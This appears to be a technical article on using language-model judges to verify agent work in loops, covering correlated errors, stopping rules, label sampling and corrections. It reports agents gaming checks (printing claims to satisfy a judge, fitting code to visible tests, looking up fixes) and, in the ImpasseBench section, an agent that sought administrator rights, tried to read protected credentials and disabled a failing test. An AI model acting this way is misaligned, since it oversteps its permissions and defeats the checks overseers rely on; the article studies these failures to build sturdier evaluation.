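If two judges each pass 15% of wrong work and their errors are independent, both will pass 2.25% of it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, both will pass 4.9%. The second judge then removes about two thirds of the first one's false acceptances, compared with 85% if the errors were independent.

Judges may make the same errors partly because of the question itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlated with those of decision models, a different type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible explanations include over-literal readings and conventions that the criteria never stated. For instance, if the handbook does not define net sales, several unrelated judges may all choose the most common meaning. Defining the term would then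 help more than adding another judge.

#### Preference for a model's own work

Shared blind spots differ from *self-preference*, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as judge. A judge with this bias might accept a mistake in its own work but reject it in another model's, while a judge with a shared blind spot would miss it in both.

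The evidence for self-preference is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found it in every judge it tested on text about images, along with signs that Qwen models favoured other Qwen models. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for answers by three models and found no significant preference for a judge's own model family.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's scores for agents' calls to software tools with a program's scores. On average, GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within the range of its errors on four other models' work. But when it judged whether the calls were in the right order, it overrated its own work by 0.172 and no other model's by more than 0.008. An average can therefore hide a strong bias in one part of the judgment. A bias about order may matter in coding,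 where the right steps in the wrong order can give a wrong result.

#### Whether a different model helps

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. Claude and three other models reviewed the work, and a program counted how many of the 150 errors each review found.

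One review by the stronger GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.3%, which was not significantly better than the 28.6% for one review by Claude in a new conversation. But the two models found partly different errors, so pairing them helped.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in new conversations | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, on 29 of the pieces | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
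| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once, on the same 29 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two reviews by Claude. Its lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was small enough to be due to chance, so much of the gain may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than Claude's own review, with an F1 of 24.0% when it saw the original request and 27.0% when it did not. Claude's single reviews scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's on code (40.7% against 37.2%), but GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials.

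The size of the gain is uncertain. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three sets of reviews of the same work, and the table uses the best set. Across all the sets, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the 150 errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Even the best mixed pair missed 65 errors. Most of Claude's reviews in the set used were in English, but the program compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the original model output. The reviewers only listed errors, so the study does not measure false acceptances.

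A different model can also introduce new mistakes. In a keyword search of the other models' false alarms, Song attributed 9% to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were reports that a real feature or tool did not exist. A judge that can run the code could immediately check whether it does.

The worst option was having Claude review the work a second time in the same conversation. Its F1 score was 21.7%, significantly below that of a review in a new conversation. A judge used in a loop should therefore start each review without its previous reasoning.

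A reasonable design uses one judge for every round and calls a capable model from another developer only when the first judge accepts the work. Work that the first judge rejects goes back to the worker anyway, so a second opinion would add expense without preventing a false acceptance. If the second model rejects the work, the program should confirm the specific fault before the worker changes anything. Otherwise, the worker will act on false rejections from both models.

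### Revising until the judge approves

A loop ends when the judge accepts, so a flawed judge gets repeated chances to accept wrong work. Suppose a task is beyond the worker, so every version is wrong. If the judge passes 15% of wrong versions and its errors are independent, it has about a 96% chance of accepting at least one of 20. Correlated verdicts lower that chance, but feedback can raise it again because the worker revises each version to address what the judge said was missing.

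For example, a judge might reject the Kestrel Books total of €48,300 because the output does not show that the code subtracted refunds. The worker should correct the calculation, but it could instead just add a line that prints "refunds subtracted". A judge that relies on the printed output might then accept the same total.

The clearest evidence of this effect comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages and compared judges for scoring them. When the judge looked at the code and static screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. When the judge operated the page in a browser, the models did better on test tasks and the length of their code stayed stable.

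Tests can fail in the same way. During training on software issues, some agents passed the tests by looking up the original fix online or by fitting their code to the visible tests. The Qwen Team added a monitor that read each agent's actions and penalised known shortcuts. When agents were trained without the monitor, 28.6% of attempts on three benchmarks passed the tests but triggered the monitor when it was used to check them. Training with it reduced that figure to 0.6% and raised the share that passed without triggering it from 40.2% to 60.5%. Since the same monitor guided the training and counted the shortcuts, a new kind of shortcut could have gone unpenalised and uncounted. The team tried to limit this by regularly reviewing attempts and adding new patterns to the monitor.

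The Qwen Team concludes from such cases that no fixed scoring method stays effective as the worker improves. Several methods did fail in the experiments, but this doesn't establish that all of them would, and the browser-based judge did not fail during the reported training. Training also puts far more pressure on a judge than an ordinary loop does, because it changes the model itself over a very large number of attempts, while a loop changes only the text the worker sees over perhaps 20 rounds.

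Milder signs of the same problem appear in loops. In Anthropic's design experiments, which ran for 5 to 15 rounds, the scores generally rose before levelling off. Yet the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, and the designs tended to become more complex as the worker responded to feedback. Kwok and colleagues found that a judge's scores tended to rise even during attempts that eventually failed. The workers may have adapted to the judge's weaknesses, but later work can also be worse for other reasons. Either way, a rising score is weak evidence of progress when the same judge also gives the feedback.

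The best protection is evidence that the worker cannot produce by changing its wording. One example is the earlier check that adds invented payments to a copy of the Kestrel Books table. The judge should use new amounts each time so that the worker cannot write code for one known test. The worker can still have other checks to run while it works. Multi-step SWE gives the agent public checks and uses hidden ones for grading.

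Feedback should identify the broken requirement and the evidence that it is broken, without revealing the hidden test. If the worker needs to see the test to fix the problem, the program should replace that test before the next verdict. A judge that has given no feedback can make the final decision, and using a different model for this judge helps for the same reason as before. The program should also save earlier versions of the work and run the same checks on them at the end, because the last version may not be the best.

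## When to stop the loop

In most loops the judge's first acceptance ends the run, so the risk grows with every round, as in the earlier examples with four unfinished states. In general, if the plan goes through n incomplete states and the judge passes each with probability a, independently of the others, then:

P(stopping too early) = 1 − (1 − a)^n

Suppose a run passes through five incomplete states, close to the average for DS-STAR's hard tasks, and the judge's errors are independent. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of incomplete states would then stop 23% of runs early, and one that passes 10% would stop 41% early. To keep early stops below 5%, the judge could pass only about 1% of incomplete states, far below most measured rates. The risk is lower if the judge's errors tend to fall in the same runs, but it can't be lower than the error rate for a single state.

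### Why more attempts do not make an accepted answer safer

The formula describes a worker that makes progress. Other workers discard their solution after each refusal and start again, so every round is a fresh attempt. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the chance that the judge passes right work, and a the chance that it passes wrong work. Then:

share of accepted work that is right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)a)

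One model that judged its own formal specifications accepted right ones at a rate of t = 0.92 and wrong ones at a rate of a = 0.26. At these rates, if 30% of attempts are right, the share of accepted attempts that are right is 0.276 / (0.276 + 0.182), or about 60%. Halving a to 0.13 raises that share to 75%.

The formula does not include the number of attempts. The table shows a loop that stops at the first acceptance, with a = 0.26.

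| Attempts allowed | Loop accepts a right answer | Loop accepts a wrong answer | Loop accepts nothing | Right share of accepted answers | Same share if half the tasks are unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 43% | 28% | 29% | 60% | 56% |
| 5 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 60% | 47% |
| 20 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 42% |

More attempts add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. The last column shows a more realistic case, in which each attempt has a 0.6 chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, so the average is still 0.3. The solvable tasks leave the loop early, and the unsolvable ones stay until the judge wrongly accepts an answer. Answers accepted on the first attempt are right 60% of the time, compared with only 9% for those accepted on the fifth.

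### Evidence from repeated attempts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this effect with real code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models solve short Python tasks many times, accepted the solutions that passed the benchmarks' ordinary unit tests, and then ran much larger test suites to find out which accepted solutions were right. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong solutions among those accepted. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

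The researchers also gave each right answer a value of 1 and each accepted wrong answer a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison, even with no penalty for computing. With a high enough penalty for wrong answers, the best number was zero.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show why. Each attempt had an 87% chance of being correct on 58% of the tasks, but only a 13% chance on the other 42%. The tests passed all correct solutions and a quarter of incorrect ones. These numbers give the following chances for each attempt if the tests rejected all earlier ones.

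| Attempt | Right, and passes | Wrong, and passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |

A further attempt is worth making if:

V × P(right and passes) > L × P(wrong and passes) + c

V is the value of a right answer, L is the loss from a wrong one, and c is the cost of the attempt. If L equals V and c is negligible, the model should stop after two attempts. If L is twice V, it should stop after one. If L is more than about five times V, it should not try at all.

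The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

They considered false rejections less serious because the worker can try again. They noted that a check might reject every correct solution to a task, but did not know whether this happens in practice. It did in one set of experiments by Yin and colleagues, where between 68 and 75 of the 222 checks that GPT-6 Astra wrote rejected every solution, right or wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 defects in the hidden checks of its own benchmark, of which 24 made checks reject correct work and 2 made them accept wrong work.

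*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extended the theory to tasks of unequal difficulty and to judges that repeat their mistakes, both of which matter in practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On a related set of problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

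A loop therefore cannot rely on a majority vote over several verdicts. Suppose a judge passes right work 90% of the time. Half of the wrong work contains plausible mistakes, and the judge passes this half 70% of the time and never passes the rest. Taking the majority of three verdicts raises the share of right work accepted from 90% to 97.2%, a factor of 1.08. But it raises the share of wrong work accepted from 35% to 39.2%, a factor of 1.12, so accepted work becomes slightly less reliable. Iyengar proved that voting lowers the ceiling on reliability exactly when the factor for wrong work is larger. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

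If more attempts help only on some tasks, a team should use them on those tasks. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) analyses how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then after k attempts, the next one adds p(1 − p)^k to the expected number of solved tasks. With k = 4, that is about 0.08 for a task with p = 0.2, but less than 0.02 for an easy task with p = 0.6 and about 0.01 for a nearly hopeless one with p = 0.01.

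Estimating p is hard. Bae estimated it from a related model's earlier runs on the same tasks, which raised the share of tasks solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per task. The gain held when the judge rejected 20% of correct work but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong work. For new tasks, quick estimates of difficulty gave almost no benefit. This method could suit a company that runs the same reports every month, but not an analyst with a new question.

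### Why DS-STAR gained from more rounds

DS-STAR's results appear to contradict this. Nam and colleagues ran it with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rounds, and its accuracy on DABstep rose with the limit. On hard tasks, accuracy improved with each increase.

A round in DS-STAR usually extends a plan instead of starting a new one, so the chance that the work is right starts near zero and grows. If a task needs six rounds, DS-STAR cannot solve it with a limit of five, however good the judge is. With a limit of ten and a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of incomplete states, the plan reaches its sixth round in 0.95^5, or 77%, of runs, and the judge then has five chances to accept it. Hard tasks take more than five rounds on average, so a limit of five must have cut many runs short.

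DABstep's scoring also favours a high limit. DS-STAR delivers its current plan when it reaches the limit, and a wrong answer scores no lower than a missing one, so another round is unlikely to hurt the score of a run with unfinished work. In the first table of this section, the share of tasks with a right answer, which is all an accuracy score measures, more than doubles between 1 and 20 attempts, while accepted answers become no more reliable.

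Accuracy may also keep rising past the limits that Nam and colleagues tried. Iyengar showed that after N attempts, using an imperfect judge lowers accuracy by at most N × a on average, compared with using a judge that never passes wrong work. If a is 0.02, the loss after five attempts is at most ten percentage points, and accuracy can climb for many rounds before it levels off.

More rounds help a coding agent that is still making progress, but mostly add risk once it is stuck. Liu and colleagues saw both cases with the model GLM-5.3 flash. The circuit simulator it wrote got none of ten test circuits right within 100 turns, but passed when they doubled the limit. Its logic synthesizer, a program that turns hardware descriptions into circuits, still produced nothing valid after three hours with the doubled limit.

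Nam and colleagues do not report how often accepted answers were right at each limit, or whether late acceptances were less reliable than early ones. A team could test this by checking a sample of its own accepted answers and grouping the results by round. If the answers from late rounds are mostly wrong, the limit is too high, or late acceptances need an additional check.

### Stopping after passing tests

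In software engineering, a worker that runs tests produces a simple signal for when to stop. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded SWE-bench Verified runs from eight open models in two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. They scored intermediate patches with hidden tests to calculate what each run would have cost and how good its patch would have been if it had stopped earlier.

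The workers often kept working long after their own tests passed. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of those runs, it submitted the same patch it had when the tests passed.

Yang and colleagues compared three main rules:

- **First pass:** stop when the worker's tests first pass.
- **Twice passed:** stop when the tests pass again on an unchanged patch.
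- **Last pass:** let the run finish, but submit the last patch that passed if the worker changed it afterwards and never saw its tests pass again.

Last pass saves no cost, and it added at most 0.4 percentage points to the share of solved issues. For the rules that stop early, the change in that share is:

ΔQ = −r × u × δ

- r is the share of runs that the rule stops.
- u is the share of stopped runs in which the worker would have changed the patch later.
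- δ is the net benefit of those changes, meaning the share that would have repaired a wrong patch minus the share that would have broken a right one.

In SWE-agent, the "twice passed" rule stopped 88% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs. If the worker had continued, it would have changed 40% of those patches, and δ, the net gain in the share of changed patches that solved the issue, was 0.08. Stopping early therefore lowered the share of solved issues by 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 2.8 percentage points. In mini-SWE-agent, δ was similar, but the worker would have changed only 10% of the patches, so the loss was 0.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18 because later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the share of solved issues by 0.9 points.

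A team can get r and u from its ordinary logs and needs labelled patches only to estimate δ. If the worker rarely changes anything after its tests pass, stopping early is fairly safe whatever the value of δ.

Yang and colleagues also tried using the same model as a judge. Each time the tests passed, the model received, in a new conversation, the issue, the current patch, and the test command with its output, and decided whether to submit. The run ended the first time it decided to submit. The table compares this judge with counting rules in SWE-agent and includes the cost of the judge's calls.

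| Rule for stopping | Cost saved | Change in share of issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 59.9% | −5.4 points |
| Twice passed | 54.2% | −2.8 points |
| Four passes on the same patch | 32% to 35% | −0.6 to 0.0 points |
| Judge in a new conversation | 32.5% | −2.3 points |

Using the judge to decide when to stop lost half a point less than stopping after two passes, but that difference could easily be chance because the standard error of the two-pass rule's loss is about 1.3 points. The judge also saved much less than the two-pass rule. Waiting for four passes saved about as much as the judge, with a smaller measured loss.

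In mini-SWE-agent, the judge saved 14.0% and the "twice passed" rule saved 20.8%, each at a loss of half a point. These figures come from an older scoring method that missed some of the worker's edits. The judge was too strict, rejecting 160 of the 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests. Asking the worker whether to submit was even less useful. It chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although most of the patches it chose to keep working on were already correct.

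Counting passes works only if the worker runs the project's tests, and Qwen3-Coder-30B ran them so rarely that the twice-passed rule never stopped it. In a repeat on 386 new runs with Qwen3.6-27B, the rule saved 22.8% of the cost and lost 1.0 point, but the data could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. About 30% of the patches that passed the worker's own tests also failed the hidden tests. Stopping on these patches did little harm to the score, because the workers seldom went on to repair them, but the user still receives a wrong patch. A pass count is therefore a much better guide to whether more work will help than to whether the patch is correct.

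Data analysis tasks seldom come with tests. The nearest equivalent might be to stop when two different calculations give the same result. In DS-STAR's logged run for Rafa_AI, €2.677 appeared in three consecutive rounds before the judge accepted it. Nobody has tested this rule, and a worker that misunderstands net sales can get the same wrong answer, €48,300, twice.

A fixed turn limit did worse than counting passes because it doesn't depend on the state of the work. Yang and colleagues evaluated a limit that ended each run at the 75th percentile of normal run length. It cut costs by 13% to 21% but lost 8 to 16 points. Submitting the current patch at the limit reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points. A turn limit is therefore better as a backup than as the usual way to stop.

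With perfect hindsight, stopping each run at the best moment would have saved 75% of Qwen3.6-27B's cost in mini-SWE-agent. Nearly half of that saving would have come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never produced a correct patch.

### Handing the task back

When a worker fails because it lacks something that more rounds can't supply, such as a permission, a file or a definition, the loop should return the task to a person. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents do this. Each test takes one of 102 solvable repair tasks and adds one of 12 faults to the environment, such as a read-only source folder or a missing package. For most faults, a reference card defines the evidence needed to establish what the worker can still do. That evidence includes reasonable attempts at recovery, so a single error message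 is rarely enough.

Eight models produced 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. On faults that required outside help, 98.6% of the runs collected enough evidence, but 33.5% continued until they used up their budget. In one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that only the system administrator could change. By step 5, the system had denied its edit, shown it who owned the folder and refused its request to change the permissions. The model then tried to gain administrator rights and to read protected credentials, and it disabled the failing test.

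Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that ends the run and sends a person a ticket. The tool cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence from 3.89% to 0.68%. It hardly helped Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it, so they added a monitor for that model. The monitor is a set of fixed rules in the surrounding program that detects the pattern of evidence and prompts the agent to review the remaining work. On separate tasks, it raised the success rate from 7.6% to 21.8% once the fault was gone.

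Handing work back too early is also a mistake, and the new tool caused a few such handoffs. Some faults clear after a retry, and others block only the tests, so the worker can still finish the code and mark it as unverified. A judge in a loop therefore needs more verdicts than "sufficient" and "insufficient".

| Verdict | Kestrel Books example | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The total is €42,600, and a second calculation agrees | Delivers the answer |
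| Continue | The total of €48,300 includes refused payments | Returns the specific fault to the worker |
| Accept as unverified | The total looks right, but the accounts needed for a comparison are offline | Delivers the answer and names the missing check |
| Hand back | No file lists the country of shop 14 | Asks the analyst for it |

DS-STAR has no way to return a task as unanswerable. If the data is insufficient to answer the question, DS-STAR continues until the judge mistakenly stops the loop or the rounds run out.

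A handoff is useful only if the next person can continue the work from it. In a language model's review, almost all the tickets named the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and the state of its checks. In a good ticket for the sales by country, the agent would report that its code has assigned €37,600 to countries and that €5,000 from shop 14 remains unassigned, which together make up the €42,600 in the payments table. The agent would then ask for the shop's country and leave the code ready to run again.

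### Budgets and checks that the worker cannot change

Even a good stopping rule fails if the worker can influence it. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) define a loop as a worker, a completion check that the worker cannot write to, and a budget that the operator declares before the run. A step counts as done only when the check has recorded its verdict in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, whatever the worker claims. The program enforces the budget during and between attempts, and reserves part of it so that a forced stop still leaves a written handoff.

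The budget must also cover repairs, in which a failure late in the work sends the worker back to a step it had already completed. If step i may take m_i attempts and the whole run may make R repairs, then:

largest possible number of attempts = (R + 1) × Σ_i m_i

Four steps with three attempts each have 12 attempts, and two repairs can each restore all 12, so a run can take at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. The limit on repairs has to apply to the whole run. If each step had its own limit, two steps could keep reopening each other forever, because every repair restores the attempts of the steps it reopens. DS-STAR's limit on rounds does apply to the whole run, since deleting steps from the plan doesn't restore any rounds.

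These guarantees mean that the loop ends and that a check has approved the result, but the check may be poor. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faulty checks in a catalogue of loops that developers had already reviewed and released. Many such checks pass when the thing they should examine is missing. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but its search pattern was built from a list of known cases, so it did not cover citations in an unfamiliar format. For Kestrel Books, a check that the output contains no refused payments would pass an empty file. It should first require that the file exists and contains payments. Other faulty checks rely on a value the worker supplies, such as a row count it wrote in its report.

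The repaired checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but the researchers had used the same kinds of faults to guide the repairs. When they introduced new kinds of damage, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of the pieces.

Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a language model as judge only alongside a fixed check, and both must accept the work. For any single verdict, adding the judge cannot increase false acceptances, even if the worker's text manipulates it. But this proof does not cover a loop in which the worker tries again after each refusal. Suppose 30% of attempts are right, and the fixed check passes all of these and 40% of the wrong ones. Without a judge, about 52% of accepted work is right. If a judge then accepts 90% of the right work and 50% of the wrong work that passed the check, this rises to 66%. If it instead accepts 50% of the right work and 80% of the wrong work,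 the figure falls to 40%, because the extra refusals give the worker more chances to produce wrong work that passes. To improve on the check alone, the judge must be more likely to accept right work than wrong work among the attempts that pass the check.

Released tools offer parts of this design. Microsoft's Agent Framework can rerun an agent when an evaluator or a fixed condition calls for it, up to a set number of iterations. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this evaluator runs in the same software environment as the agent, so the agent may be able to affect it. The judge in Anthropic's Claude Code can end a run by declaring the goal impossible, but it relies on what appears in the conversation. A team can reduce this weakness by keeping the tests where the agent cannot edit them and having another program run them and add the output to the conversation.

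## Measuring a judge with few or no labels

Published error rates vary too much for a team to rely on them, so the team has to measure the judge on its own work. This requires some expert labels, although a few weaknesses can be found without any.

### Sampling and labelling

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Save everything the judge received at each verdict, together with the verdict.
2. Draw states at random from real runs, including unfinished ones, and take only one state from each run.
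3. Ask someone who knows the data to label each state as sufficient or insufficient, without seeing the judge's verdict.
4. Calculate the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate separately.

The limit of one state per run matters because states from the same run often contain the same mistake, so ten of them provide much less information than ten states from separate runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated a similar problem with eight equally good systems and ten tasks from each of 40 repositories. Treating all the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

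The judge rejects most states, so a random sample contains few accepted ones. A team can label extra accepted states, but it must then weight the results. Suppose the judge accepted 150 of 1,000 states and rejected the other 850, and the expert labels 60 from each group.

| | Passed by the judge | Refused by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 150 | 850 |
| Labelled | 60 | 60 |
| Insufficient among the labelled | 20 | 54 |
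| Estimated insufficient among all | 50 | 765 |

Without weighting, the false acceptance rate appears to be 20 / (20 + 54), or 27%. The correct estimate is 50 / (50 + 765), or about 6%.

Labels can be wrong too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that 80 of 360 labels for customer-service episodes needed adjudication between two annotators. Even a few wrong labels can distort a low error rate. If a judge passes 2 of 50 insufficient states, its false acceptance rate is 4%. If the expert mislabels five sufficient states as insufficient, and the judge rightly passes all five, the measured rate rises to 7 of 55, or 13%.

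The expert should therefore recheck the states where the label and the verdict conflict. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of the test-based labels in the study of 35 coding agents, using the developers' own patch for comparison. GPT-5.5 disputed 23% of the "failed" labels on patches that most judges had accepted, and 49% of the "passed" labels on patches that most had rejected. Where all the judges agreed with the tests, it disputed only 3% of the labels. GPT-5.5 may sometimes have been wrong, but the pattern suggests that label errors are concentrated among the conflicts. The expert should also recheck some cases without a conflict, because correcting labels that conflict with the judge's verdicts can only raise its measured accuracy.

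It also helps to record the kind of fault, because a judge with an acceptable average can still miss every fault of one kind. In the same customer-service comparison, both judges passed all ten episodes in which the agent had committed to an action too early and the annotators had independently agreed on the label.

### What a small sample can show

A judge that passes none of the insufficient states in a sample may still have a substantial false acceptance rate. If the true rate is a, the chance of seeing no false acceptance in n independent insufficient states is (1 − a)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

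highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Insufficient states, none of them passed | Highest plausible false acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

If the judge passes 3 of 60 insufficient states, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%. The same calculation applies to false rejections, with n as the number of sufficient states.

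A loop with five incomplete states needs a judge that passes only about 1% of insufficient states. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300 insufficient states, with the judge passing none of them. Few teams will label that many, but a sample of 60 is enough to expose a judge that passes a quarter of insufficient states.

### Correcting a success rate

Teams also use a judge's verdicts to report how often an agent succeeds. The share of work that the judge accepts is a biased estimate of that success rate, because it includes false acceptances and leaves out false rejections. If t and a are again the shares of right and wrong work that the judge passes, then:

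accepted share = true rate × t + (1 − true rate) × a

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (accepted share − a) / (t − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

The judge of formal specifications that Agarwal and colleagues measured accepted 92% of correct specifications (t = 0.92) and 26% of incorrect ones (a = 0.26). If it accepts 70% of a new set, the estimated share of correct specifications is (0.70 − 0.26) / (0.92 − 0.26), or about 67%. The correction is small because the correct specifications it rejects nearly offset the incorrect ones it accepts. These errors offset each other less when most of the specifications are wrong. If the same judge accepts 39%, the estimated share is only about 20%.

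Errors in t and a carry through to the result. The table keeps the accepted share at 70%.

| | a = 0.16 | a = 0.26 | a = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.87 | 76% | 72% | 67% |
| t = 0.92 | 71% | 67% | 61% |
| t = 0.97 | 67% | 62% | 56% |

If θ is the corrected rate and q the accepted share, the approximate standard error is:

SE(θ) = √( q(1 − q)/n + θ² × t(1 − t)/m_t + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m_a ) / (t − a)

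Here n is the number of verdicts used to compute the accepted share, and m_t and m_a are the numbers of labelled right and wrong cases. Agarwal and colleagues had 336 right and 191 wrong cases. When n is very large, the 95% interval around 67% is about ±4 points with that many labels and ±13 points with 30 cases of each kind. More verdicts shrink only the first term, so they cannot make up for a lack of labels. A small t − a magnifies all three terms.

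Resampling is another way to get the interval. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers redrew the papers and both rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

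*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to convert a required rate of correct work into a minimum rate at which the judge should accept work. If at least 80% of the work must be right, the judge in the example should accept at least 0.26 + 0.66 × 0.80, or about 79%, plus a margin for uncertainty.

#### Limits of the correction

The correction does not apply to the answers that a loop delivers. If the loop stops at the first answer the judge accepts, the accepted share among answers delivered this way is always 100%, which the correction turns into an impossible true rate of 112%. A team can estimate how many delivered answers are right by labeling a random sample of them.

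Correcting the judge's verdicts may not save any labels either. In the example, an interval of ±5 points would take about 340 labels if the expert labelled a random sample of the work. Estimating t and a well enough to get the same interval would take about 380, even with the best split between right and wrong cases. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 56 pairs of models on multiple-choice questions, with one model answering and the other judging. The judge saved labels in only 6 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting those verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as direct labelling. The main reason to estimate t and a is therefore that the loop's safety depends on them.

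Other methods use the same labels more efficiently, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several. One of them starts from the expert's labels and uses the verdicts only for an adjustment:

estimate = share right in the labelled sample + λ × (accepted share overall − accepted share in the sample)

Suppose the expert finds that 66 of 100 randomly chosen answers are right. The judge accepted 72 of these 100 answers and 70% of all answers, so the sample was probably slightly better than average. With a weight λ of 0.7, the estimated share of all answers that are right is 66 + 0.7 × (70 − 72), or 64.6%. If the judge can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, the best weight is close to zero, and the estimate stays close to the expert's 66%.

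### When to measure again

A judge's error rates depend heavily on which agent did the work, so they can change even when the judge stays the same. Rates measured on one version of an agent may be wrong for the next.

Li tested this on 20 pairs of successive versions with three judges, using each judge's error rates on the old version to correct the new version's success rate. The correction made the estimated difference between the versions less accurate in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of this increase came from the correction magnifying sampling error. But in simulations where the judge's errors did not depend on the version, the average error grew only 1.7-fold, compared with more than fivefold in the real data.

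The error from using old rates is:

error in the true rate = (true rate × change in t + (1 − true rate) × change in a) / (old t − old a)

Suppose a new worker is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes look more convincing, so the judge's rate of accepting wrong work, a, has risen from 0.26 to 0.36. The judge accepts 75.2% of the worker's output. Estimating accuracy from that figure with the old rates gives 74.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. If the old t − a, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong work, had been 0.30 instead of 0.66, the same rise in a would have caused an error of 10 points. In Li's version pairs, the median t − a was between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the judge.

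*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that shared rates can even reverse a comparison. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same rates widened the gap to 33 points. The judge's t − a was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

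Uncorrected verdicts are also risky for deciding whether to upgrade an agent. After one change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of issues it solved fell by 0.4 percentage points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol. *GAUGE* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the worse of two customer-service agents in 31% of pairs whose true success rates were less than ten points apart.

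These results suggest the following schedule.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The worker gets a new model, prompt or tool | Label a fresh random sample of its states |
| The judge gets a new model, prompt or kind of evidence | Rerun it on the saved, labelled states, including some that nobody used for tuning |
| The tasks or data change, or runs become longer | Label states from the new runs |
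| No known change | Rerun the judge regularly on a fixed labelled set, and label a few current states |

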